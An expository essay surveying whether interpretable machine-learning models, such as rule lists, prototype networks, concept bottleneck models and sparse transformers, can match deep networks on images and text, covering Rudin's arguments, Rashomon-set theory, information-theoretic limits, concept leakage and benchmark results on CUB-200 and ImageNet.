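# Whether interpretable models can compete with deep learning in vision and language

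## What is being compared, and what "competitive" means

An interpretable model is a machine-learning model designed so that people can follow some or all of its computation, which makes the explanation of an answer part of how the model computes it. Researchers also call such models inherently interpretable or white-box. The usual contrast is with deep learning, the family of methods behind today's image-recognition and language systems. A deep network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, using millions or billions of numerical weights set during training. A person can read every weight and still not know why the network labelled a photograph as a sparrow.

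Interpretable models have a long record in medicine and criminal justice, where the input is usually a table of facts about a person. Researchers disagree about whether such models can match deep networks on photographs and text. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from researchers making different comparisons. Some compare an interpretable version of a network with the original, while others compare interpretable models with the best existing system. A model can match the original network and still fall far behind the best system.

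No single definition of interpretability fits every field. The Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, described an interpretable model as one with a constrained form, where the constraint makes the model useful to someone or reflects known structure in the domain. A rule that predicted risk may never fall as a certain variable rises would count. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote the idea as an optimisation problem. Training searches a class of models for the model f that minimises

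average loss on the data + C × interpretability penalty(f), subject to an interpretability constraint on f.

The constant C sets how much extra error the designer will accept for a more readable model. Ordinary deep learning omits both the penalty for unreadability and the constraint.

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if it is a trade secret. Only complexity matters for the comparison with deep learning. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the formula were published. A deep network remains a black box even when anyone can download its weights, because it is too complicated to understand.

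A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A common example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered to a prediction. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. She also objects that when an explanation is right 90 percent of the time, users cannot know in which cases it is wrong. Post-hoc methods do have the advantage of leaving the network, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. Interpretability can reduce accuracy only when designers change the model itself.

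### Three degrees of interpretability

Models at one end of the range are simple enough for a person to work through by hand. Rudin gives the example of a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising the share of misclassified cases plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, each extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. This group also includes short decision trees and sparse linear models, the latter of which add up points for a few facts.

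Most interpretable models for images are instead deep networks with one readable stage. A large, usually pretrained network, called the backbone, turns the image into numerical features, and the readable stage uses those features to make a prediction. In the design that Rudin describes, this stage measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble prototypes, which are parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. A weighted sum of the similarities determines the species. In a concept bottleneck model, the readable stage scores human-named concepts, such as "blue wings" and "hooked bill", and predicts from those scores alone.

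*Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*, a 2025 survey by Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, calls interpretability strong when a model's readable component contributes directly to the output, and weak when it contributes only indirectly, for instance by shaping the training loss. Prototype and concept bottleneck models are strongly interpretable in this sense, but that doesn't mean a person can check all of their reasoning. In a prototype network, a person can check the weighted sum but not why the backbone treats two patches of feathers as similar, and much of the hard visual processing happens in the backbone.

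A more demanding approach constrains every layer. For example, training a weight-sparse version of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, forces most of the weights to zero, so each unit connects to few others and researchers have fewer paths to trace. Nobody could work through such a network by hand as they could a rule list. But it has no opaque backbone to do the difficult part of the task, so equal accuracy would be a much stronger result here than in a model with a single readable stage on top of such a backbone.

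### Why pixels and words are harder than tables

In a table, each column already has a meaning, such as age or the number of past strokes, so a doctor or judge can dispute a rule that uses it. People defined these quantities before any algorithm was applied to the data.

A photograph of a bird at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for vision networks, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, none of which means anything alone. If the bird moves slightly to the left, many of these numbers change even though the species is the same. Sparsity, the standard way to make models of tabular data readable, doesn't help with raw pixels. Rudin and her co-authors ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They also class words as "raw" data, which seems a little strong, since "dreadful" in a film review carries information by itself.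 But the meaning of most words does depend on their neighbours, and "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence.

A model for raw data therefore has to build its own meaningful quantities before it can use them to make predictions. Deep networks do this very well, but the quantities they build have no names. According to Rudin and colleagues, most algorithms, including neural networks, generally predict about equally well on tables, but neural networks currently do better than other approaches on raw data. So an interpretable model for images or text is nearly always a neural network with added constraints.

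Even among readable methods for tables, the choice matters more for some problems than for others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods, nine for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no classification, on 216 real-world datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each column, ranked first at predicting quantities. They had a slight edge in classification, but most of the other methods had no stable ranking. Readability could also lengthen training. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took roughly a hundred times as long as the ordinary tree-building method. The study included no black-box models, so it cannot show whether the interpretable methods were less accurate than those models.

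### The "myth" and the chart

In her 2018 paper, Rudin calls it a myth that "there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". Her claim allows for a trade-off in some cases, and applies particularly to structured data with naturally meaningful features. For such data, she writes, complex classifiers such as deep networks and random forests often perform no better than logistic regression or short rule lists, once the data is properly prepared.

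Her supporting cases mostly fit that scope. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it improved the results significantly, and the most accurate final models were sparse. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it; an interpretable model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. She also reports that the three-rule list above matches COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs, on data from Broward County, Florida. This comparison is weak evidence about deep learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than with a standard machine-learning algorithm.

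Rudin is more careful about computer vision. She grants that deep learning has "major performance gains" there and that interpretability is much harder to define, but argues that designers can still build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy. Her evidence is the prototype network, which she says is about as accurate as the black box it was derived from. She says she aims to show that accurate interpretable models *could* exist in such domains. She also gives a theoretical reason for optimism, which is that when many models perform almost equally well on a dataset, at least one of them is probably interpretable.

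Three years later, Rudin and colleagues went further, writing that many techniques gain substantial interpretability without sacrificing accuracy, even on the most challenging vision benchmarks, and that no scientific evidence supports a general trade-off between the two. They cite half a dozen vision papers in support but give no comparable list for language. They also concede that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly in very small models. This matters for language, where sparsity is one of the main ways to make a whole network readable.

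The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set out the opposing view in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), its August call for proposals for a research programme on explainable AI. The announcement asserted "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees the reverse. A famous chart from the programme plots families of methods on those two axes. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. Rudin reproduced it as a "fictional depiction" and doubts that anyone would think it fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network.

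Rudin is right that the chart is not evidence. The programme's own staff, Gunning and Aha, called it "notional" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) and wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension. The sentence behind the chart is still a fair description of images, where a decision tree on raw pixels is far less accurate than a deep network. But neither the sentence nor the chart shows how much accuracy a deep network would lose if its designers made part of it readable. DARPA evidently thought the loss avoidable, since the programme set out to improve explainability "while maintaining a high level of learning performance".

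More recently, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for analysing and adjusting large language models, names concept bottleneck models and weight-sparse transformers as intrinsically interpretable designs. It says such models "typically underperform black-box architectures on large-scale, complex tasks". The remark comes in a passage on future directions, with one citation and no figures, so it is better read as informed opinion than as a measurement. It is compatible with Rudin's claim about prototype networks, because she compared a network with its own interpretable version, while the survey is about whether interpretable designs could replace transformers at the level of the best current systems.

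### Four senses of "competitive"

In Rudin's matched comparison, the interpretable model and the black box share a backbone, training data and training budget, so any difference in score is due to the design. If a standard network identifies 85 percent of birds and its prototype version 84 percent, the interpretable design lowered accuracy by one point. This is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of a constraint, but a careful designer can match a poorly tuned or outdated baseline without matching any model that people would use.

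Accuracy per unit of compute is a different test. An interpretable model may match the black box's score only with more training or a larger network, so the useful figure is how many times as much compute it needs. A small gap in score can mean a large gap in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A design with 5 percent higher error at every size would then need about 2.7 times the compute to catch up (1.05 to the power 20). Whether this multiple grows with model size matters more than its value at any one size.

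Buyers and users mostly care about the gap to the frontier, which is the difference in performance between an interpretable model and the best system available at the time, whatever its size. This gap shows how much performance someone would give up today by choosing the interpretable model, but it reflects differences in spending as well as design. Developers have spent far more on the largest black boxes than on any interpretable model, so a wide gap does not by itself show that interpretability reduces performance.

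The remaining sense of "competitive" is breadth of tasks. A general-purpose language model translates, summarises and writes code with one set of weights, and some vision models can sort images into categories for which they had no training examples (zero-shot classification). An interpretable bird classifier can match its black-box counterpart on birds but be useless for anything else, and critics say that interpretable models are generally confined to single tasks.

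### The yardsticks

CUB-200, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds, is the standard test for prototype and concept models. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with only about 30 training photographs per species. Annotators marked the positions of body parts in every photograph and recorded attributes such as bill shape and wing colour. The dataset favours both kinds of model, because the annotations suit concept models and the visible differences between species' body parts suit prototype models. Scores depend on whether researchers crop each photograph to the bird and on the data they used to pretrain the backbone, so a matched comparison has to hold both fixed.

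ImageNet is broader and much larger. Its usual version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to household objects. Researchers normally report top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's top prediction is correct. ImageNet does not come with a list of concepts for each picture, so designers of concept models must get them from another source.

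For language models the basic measure is perplexity, which tracks how badly a model predicts unseen text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Two perplexities are comparable only when both models split the same test text into tokens in the same way. Because perplexity changes smoothly as models grow, it suits comparisons of compute even among small models.

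Perplexity does not directly show whether a model can do anything useful, so researchers also use exams such as MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 14,000 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and elementary mathematics. Guessing gives a score of 25 percent. The best systems now score so close to the ceiling that MMLU barely separates them, but it still distinguishes a capable general model from a weak one. It is much less useful for comparing small language models, because their scores can stay near chance while their perplexity steadily improves. If a small interpretable model and a small black box both scored 26 percent, that would not show that interpretability does not reduce performance.

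## Theory: must an interpretable model be less accurate?

Rudin's theoretical case for accurate interpretable models relies on the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for when many different models fit the same dataset about equally well. Rudin expects at least one of those models to be interpretable. Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

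### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this argument into theorems. They start from a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. The Rashomon set contains every model whose average error on the training data is within a small margin θ of the best:

Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ }.

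The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in a class that are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose a class has 100,000 models and 1 percent of them are nearly as good as the best. A random sample of 526 models has only about a half-percent chance of including none of these good models. So a much smaller class is very likely to contain a good model if it is spread through the larger class as evenly as a random sample.

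Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones, so their main theorem assumes instead that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that models with similar outputs have similar errors. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model that is also accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity would not generally occur together.

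Measuring a Rashomon set directly is usually impractical, but an indirect test takes little computation. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, its Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model. Semenova and colleagues studied 52 datasets from a public repository, fitting decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, the error fell at first and then levelled off, after which extra complexity only reduced the share of good models.

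The same test is discouraging for images and text, where neural networks outperform very different algorithms.

Rashomon sets may also be smaller for images. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* attributes the Rashomon effect to noise in the world, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) develops the same idea. A person's age and criminal record leave much uncertainty about whether that person will be arrested in the future, so many different rules predict arrests about equally well. By contrast, a clear photograph of a sparrow is usually enough to identify the species. Next-word prediction is noisier, since most sentences can continue in several ways, but that doesn't make the predictable part of language simple.

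Many different deep networks can be nearly equally accurate on the same task, partly because they often have more adjustable weights than training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, yet any two networks disagreed on an average of about 16 percent of the images. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to 2.4 points.

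They found similar variety in language. They pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and adapted each copy 20 times to the task of rating how similar two sentences are. The resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

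So test accuracy only partly determines a network's internal behaviour, and designers may be able to impose further requirements with little or no loss of accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this is possible for requirements about how a model behaves on new kinds of data. This gives Rudin's argument limited support, because all 50 image networks were equally unreadable, and the experiment gives no evidence that a readable model could be as accurate.

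An accurate, interpretable model may exist but be hard to find. A procedure that selects only for accuracy returns an arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, so finding an interpretable one takes a deliberate search. Semenova and colleagues note that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Some algorithms are sometimes fast in practice. CORELS found the three-rule arrest list in under a minute, using theorems that eliminate most candidate lists without testing them. There is no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Rudin concedes that interpretable models "may be hard to find through optimization" and that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones.

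A bigger gap in the argument is that "simple" in the theorems refers to the size or flexibility of a class of models, not to whether a person can follow any of them. A network with one million weights is simpler in this sense than one with 25 million, but it is just as hard to understand.

For models that people can read, the assumption that a simple model lies close to every good one becomes very hard to satisfy as the number of inputs grows. Semenova and colleagues list a known result for piecewise-constant functions, the kind that decision trees compute. With N pieces and d inputs, the approximation error is at most proportional to N^(−1/d). Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many pieces, which is four times as many for two inputs and 1,024 times for ten. For the 150,528 colour values of a small photograph, the multiplier has more than 45,000 digits. Some functions are much easier to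 approximate than the bound implies, but the theorem gives no reason to expect an accurate, readable tree on raw pixels.

### What a list of concepts leaves out

The argument that interpretability must reduce accuracy comes from information theory, and it applies most directly to concept bottleneck models. Let Y be the correct answer, Z the input (or the backbone's features), C the concept scores and Ŷ the model's prediction. The mutual information I(Y;C), measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing the concept scores reduces uncertainty about the answer. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, write the limit on an interpretable model as

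I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;Z).

Here I(Y;Z) is all the information the input contains about the answer, and a black box could in principle use all of it. I(Y;C) is the part that the concept scores preserve, and I(Y;Ŷ) is the part that remains in the prediction. The model computes the concepts from the input and the prediction from the concepts. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, neither step can add information about the answer, which gives the ordering.

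Consider four equally common bird species and a model with two yes-or-no concepts.

| Species | Blue wings | Hooked bill | Best guess from the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | A |
| B | no | yes | B |
| C | yes | yes | C |
| D | yes | yes | C |

Telling four equally common species apart takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose that a photograph always settles the species, so that I(Y;Z) is also 2 bits. For half of the birds (species A and B) the concepts leave no uncertainty. For the other half they leave an even choice between C and D, which is one bit. The average uncertainty left over is

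H(Y|C) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits,

so I(Y;C) is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. The best possible model identifies every A and B and half of the remaining birds, for an accuracy of ½ + ½ × ½ = 75 percent. As long as the concept scores are strictly yes or no, neither a larger backbone nor more training photographs can raise this ceiling.

In this example I(Y;C) is smaller than I(Y;Z) because the concepts omit something relevant in the photograph. I(Y;Ŷ) can also be smaller than I(Y;C), when the readable rule is too limited to use everything in the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the label, but if all four combinations are equally common, a weighted sum with a cut-off gets at most three of them right.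 The best such rule is 75 percent accurate and keeps only about 0.31 of the one bit available. Two short if-then rules would get all four right, so here the designer can avoid the loss by choosing a different readable form.

An incomplete list of concepts is harder to fix. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines a list as complete if I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, meaning that the input X adds almost no information about the answer Y once the concepts C are known. A list for recognising reptiles that left out "scales" would be incomplete. He argues that incomplete lists are the normal case, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need.

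He also points out that models whose concepts come from automatic methods are still less accurate than black boxes, which he takes as evidence that their concept lists are incomplete too. This doesn't quite follow, because an overly simple final rule could produce the same gap.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses the consequence of an incomplete list as H(Y|C) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the answer remains after the concepts are known. Uncertainty can also remain with a perfect list, for example when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify the bird, but this limits a black box equally. The interpretable model is at a disadvantage only when the input contains information about the answer that the concepts leave out.

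An earlier theory, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), assumed there was no such disadvantage. It started from a "lossless" set of variables, for which I(Y;C) ≈ I(Y;X), and justified this with the manifold hypothesis, a standard assumption that a much smaller set of variables can capture what matters in high-dimensional data. The hypothesis makes it plausible that a photograph has a compact description, but not that people have names for the variables in it.

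The inequality also helps explain why Rudin's argument works better for tables than for images. The columns of a table can usually serve as the concepts, so I(Y;C) equals I(Y;Z) and only the form of the rule can lose information. A model for photographs can lose information in the concepts as well as in the rule. Prototype networks are less restricted than models with a fixed list of concepts, because they learn their prototypes during training to suit the task. Barbiero and colleagues therefore class them as able to match a black box's accuracy, but say that their design does not guarantee that a prototype corresponds to a human concept.

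### Sending the missing information another way

A network can sometimes pass the missing half bit through the concept scores, which is called leakage. If the scores are decimals, "hooked bill" might be 0.91 for species C and 0.97 for species D, and the final stage could use the difference to tell them apart. Leakage raises accuracy, but the score no longer means only what its name suggests. Some designers have replaced the single score for each concept with a list of numbers, partly to avoid the trade-off. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this tends to increase leakage and may make such models less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks.

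A residual channel provides the information openly, through a separate path from the input to the output. In the bird example, it needs to carry only a yes-or-no signal that separates C from D. Half the photographs need the signal, so it supplies 0.5 bits on average and raises the best possible accuracy from 75 to 100 percent.

Barbiero and colleagues give rules for designing such channels in a theory they call the Standard Interpretable Model. The theory defines interpretability relative to a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to reason, and it sets three conditions.

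Concept alignment requires the model's concept labels to mean what they mean to the user. If the user judges an enlarged apple to be bigger, the model's "size" score must rise. The size of the increase doesn't matter, since the units are arbitrary.

Concept–prediction dependency requires the concepts alone to determine the output. If turning an apple upside down changes none of its concept scores, the model's answer must stay the same.

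Under hypothesis-space alignment, the rule that connects concepts to answers must have a form the user can work through, such as a weighted sum. The theory expresses each permitted form as a mathematical test. A straight line passes the test for linear rules because its value at any point c equals the average of its values at c − δ and c + δ. The curve c² fails because that average exceeds its value at c by δ².

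Each condition can reduce the information available for prediction, so a model that meets all of them is subject to the inequality above. To recover what is lost, the authors add a residual r to the readable rule F:

output = F(concepts) + r(input).

The sum of F and the residual is a logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. Training the two together in the usual way can stop F from learning how roundness and size matter. Training adjusts weights in response to the remaining error, and if texture alone is enough to recognise apples, the residual soon removes most of that error.

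Isolating F from the residual r prevents this. The designer trains F on its own error and r on the error of the sum, with a stop-gradient operation that treats F's output as a fixed number. Training uses gradients to adjust weights, so blocking those from the sum's error keeps the residual from influencing F. Switching off the residual after training leaves the same readable model that training F alone would have produced. In the bird example, that model would still identify 75 percent of the birds.

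Consistency means that when a user corrects a concept, the whole model's logits change by the same amount as F's. For example, if changing "round" from yes to no lowers F's logit for "apple" by 0.5, it should also lower the whole model's logit by 0.5. This holds when r depends only on the input, because the correction then leaves r unchanged.

However, equal changes in the logit do not always have equal effects on the answer. Suppose F favours species C over D by 0.5, and a user's correction shifts the balance by 1 towards D. With no residual, the answer changes to D. If the residual adds 10 in favour of C, the same correction leaves the answer at C, although consistency holds in both cases.

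### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

The residual restores the accuracy, but by Barbiero and colleagues' own inequality, the model as a whole then cannot satisfy all of their interpretability conditions. They nonetheless conclude that full predictive power and these conditions can coexist in one model, which would make the trade-off "an artefact of model design".

In the bird example, photographs of C and D have identical concept scores, so concept–prediction dependency requires identical answers, but the model has to give different answers to exceed 75 percent accuracy. Similarly, in any architecture where the concepts alone determine the output, the prediction contains at most I(Y;C) bits about the correct answer. If the concept list is incomplete, this is less than a black box could use. The concepts can't explain why the model chose C over D, because the choice came entirely from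 the residual.

The paper states that most models with a residual violate concept–prediction dependency, but it counts its own design as satisfying this requirement, presumably because the readable part, F, remains intact and can be extracted. This property is useful, but it belongs to F and not to the complete model. In the paper's language-model experiment, too, the concepts predicted text far less well without the residual.

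The claim is more convincing as a criticism of how people usually train these models. Debot and Marra measured how much several existing designs rely on their residuals, which they call sidechannels. Marra also co-wrote the Standard Interpretable Model. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same when the sidechannel no longer carries information about the input. In the bird example, switching off the sidechannel changes the answer only for species D, so the score is 75 percent.

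The researchers tested designs on two image datasets. In one, the model has to add two handwritten digits, and the digits are the concepts, so the list of concepts is complete. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the sidechannel. When the researchers added a training penalty for this reliance, models that used a neural network to get from concepts to answer reached high accuracy without the sidechannel, although that network is itself hard to interpret. Models with a linear final stage were very inaccurate unless they relied on the sidechannel, because no weighted sum can express the task.

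The other dataset, CelebA, has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with attributes such as "blond hair" as concepts. These attributes do not fully determine the answers, but for a model with a linear final stage, the penalty lowered the best accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 percent. For judging whether a face was young, the model's largest weights moved from unnamed sidechannel values to concepts such as "gray hair". Much of its earlier reliance on the sidechannel was therefore an unnecessary artefact of training.

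Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote the Standard Interpretable Model, doubts that people should demand complete independence. He argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a useful model often needs extra information. He would judge the model partly by whether its accuracy improves when an expert corrects its concepts. This standard is reasonable for a doctor who wants to supply a missed finding and get a better prediction, but weaker for someone who needs to know why the model gave an answer. As Debot and Marra point out, a model can respond well to corrections while much task-relevant information still travels through the sidechannel.

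Only better concepts would remove the trade-off without leaving part of the answer unexplained. If species C has pale wing bars and species D does not, adding that concept raises I(Y;C) to the full 2 bits, and the model no longer needs a residual. Eight yes-or-no concepts could separate all 200 species in CUB-200, since they allow 256 combinations. But each concept would have to divide the species almost evenly and independently of the others, and the network would have to score all eight without error. Real concepts overlap ("black" already implies "dark"), and some visible differences have no common name. A longer list can make up for this, but it gives the user more to check.

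## Image benchmarks: models that classify by prototypes and named concepts

Prototype networks compare parts of an image with stored pieces of training photographs. Most build on ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tested first on birds in *This Looks Like That*. Rudin, who helped design ProtoPNet, cited it as evidence that interpretability need not reduce accuracy in computer vision.

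### From photograph to species

ProtoPNet's backbone is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. It turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid, and each cell holds 128 to 512 numbers that describe one region of the image.

A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as a cell. Each species has ten, so CUB-200 requires 2,000. For each prototype, the model measures the distance d to each of the 49 cells and converts it into a score:

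similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The score is high for a close match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The model keeps only the best of the 49 scores, and the position of that cell shows which part of the photograph matched. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

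Finally, the model computes a weighted sum of all 2,000 similarities for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. At the start of training, a species' own prototypes have a weight of 1 and all others a weight of −0.5. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392, so with weights of 1 these two parts would add about 10.9 to the species' total.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. It reduces classification errors, pulls some region of each photograph towards a prototype of the correct species, and pushes every region away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest region of a training photograph of the same species. Without this replacement, a prototype would be a list of numbers with no corresponding picture. Chen and colleagues proved that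 if the replacement moves the prototypes only slightly, predictions that were correct and confident stay the same. The third stage adjusts the weights in the final sum and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the model rarely identifies a bird by what it does not resemble.

### The gap depends on the rival

Chen and colleagues trained six backbones with and without the prototype layer on the same photographs, cropped to the bird. The prototype version was more accurate on the two oldest backbones, by 1.5 percentage points on VGG-16 and 2.9 on VGG-19. On the other four, it was 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate. For example, DenseNet-121 scored 80.2 percent with prototypes and 80.5 without, and ResNet-34 scored 79.2 with prototypes and 82.3 without.

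The gap was much wider against MA-CNN, the strongest rival in Chen and colleagues' comparison. This network, which learns which parts of an image to attend to, was 86.5 percent accurate on full, uncropped photographs. The three ProtoPNets trained on full photographs were between 72.7 and 75.7 percent accurate, more than 10 points lower. Adding together their scores for each class raised accuracy to 80.8 percent, still 5.7 points behind. On cropped photographs, however, another combination of three ProtoPNets reached 84.8 percent, only 0.3 points below an uninterpretable network called B-CNN. The combined versions also give a reader up to 6,000 prototypes to consider.

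Even the matched figures are somewhat uncertain. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) trained ProtoPNet with its published code and default settings. Their VGG-19 version scored 75.1 percent on cropped photographs. Chen and colleagues had reported 78.0 percent for that version and 75.1 percent for VGG-19 without prototypes, so the 2.9-point gain disappears. However, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data to prepare models for other experiments, not as a dedicated attempt at replication.

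*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that accuracy on the test images influences training in ProtoPNet's original code, and that neither ProtoPNet nor the extensions the paper reviews use a separate validation set. Their published scores are therefore probably somewhat too high.

### Prototypes on vision transformers

Later image networks are often vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and use self-attention to share information among all of them. *ProtoPFormer* (2022) reports that ProtoPNet and two related designs lost accuracy when built on these networks.

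In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2024) introduced ProtoViT, a model whose prototypes each have up to four pieces. It matches the pieces to image patches one at a time, starting with the closest match, and each new patch must be next to the last one. This lets a wing prototype change shape with the wing. On cropped CUB-200 photographs, ProtoViT scored 85.8 percent with a small transformer called CaiT-XXS, against 84.0 for the plain transformer, and it was also ahead on two other backbones. But Ma and colleagues took the plain transformers' scores from *ProtoPFormer* rather than training those networks themselves, so differences in training could explain a lead of one or two points.

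Self-attention also makes it unclear what a match means. By the time the model compares a "wing" patch with a prototype, the patch already contains information from the whole photograph. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports a new training run of ProtoViT that reached 82.5 percent on CUB-200. When each matched region was processed without the rest of the image, accuracy fell to 0.7 percent, close to chance for 200 species. Retraining the last layers under the same restriction raised it only to 15.4 percent. Using the larger parts from the paper's own model instead of ProtoViT's small regions gave 44.8 percent. ProtoViT's score therefore doesn't show that a model can match a black box by using separate parts, though ProtoViT itself may well match one.

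The same researchers built IsoPartFormer to pass this test. It divides the bird into six parts without using part labels, then processes each part separately, followed by each of the 15 pairs of parts. The score for a species is an exact sum of the contributions from parts and pairs. On a very large transformer, it reached 91.9 percent on CUB-200, the highest figure for any interpretable model discussed here. The same model with ordinary self-attention scored 92.6 percent, so isolating the parts lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The drop was larger for recognising aircraft, at 3.1 points. These drops measure the effect of isolating the parts rather than of interpretability as a whole, because the version with ordinary attention also classifies by prototypes.

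### Fewer features per class

A sum over 2,000 prototypes is too long for a person to follow in practice. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, dropped prototypes and tried to make the final step short enough to follow. They first train an ordinary network and select 50 of its features. They then link each class to about five of these features, and every link counts for or against the class by the same amount. Next, they keep the links fixed and train the network further so that the features adapt to them, then repeat the cycle. The features have no names, so someone still has to work out from example images what each one responds to, such as a bird's belly.

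On a ResNet-50 backbone, Q-SENN scored 85.9 percent on cropped CUB-200 photographs, against 86.7 for the ordinary network. On ImageNet it scored 74.3 against 76.1. When Norrenbrock and colleagues limited an ordinary network to five features per class without the extra training that adapts the features, accuracy fell to 77.7 percent on CUB-200 and 58.0 on ImageNet. Most of that loss occurred because the network had learned its features for rules that combined many more of them.

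Q-SENN scored 67.3 percent and the ordinary network 39.4 percent on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB-200 in which each species has a typical background during training but not in the test. Here the constraint made the model much more accurate, presumably because a feature shared by many species can't rely on the background of one.

*QPM* (2025) replaced Q-SENN's step-by-step selection with a single optimisation problem that gives every class exactly five features. Its successor, *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), also makes similar classes differ in just one feature where possible. For instance, shiny and bronzed cowbirds differ only in a feature for the red eye. If a photograph does not show the eye clearly, the model can return a group of black birds instead of guessing. *CHiQPM* reports that the model keeps 99 percent of the accuracy of uninterpretable models, which would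 mean a drop from 80 to 79.2 percent, and that it more than halves the accuracy gap on ImageNet.

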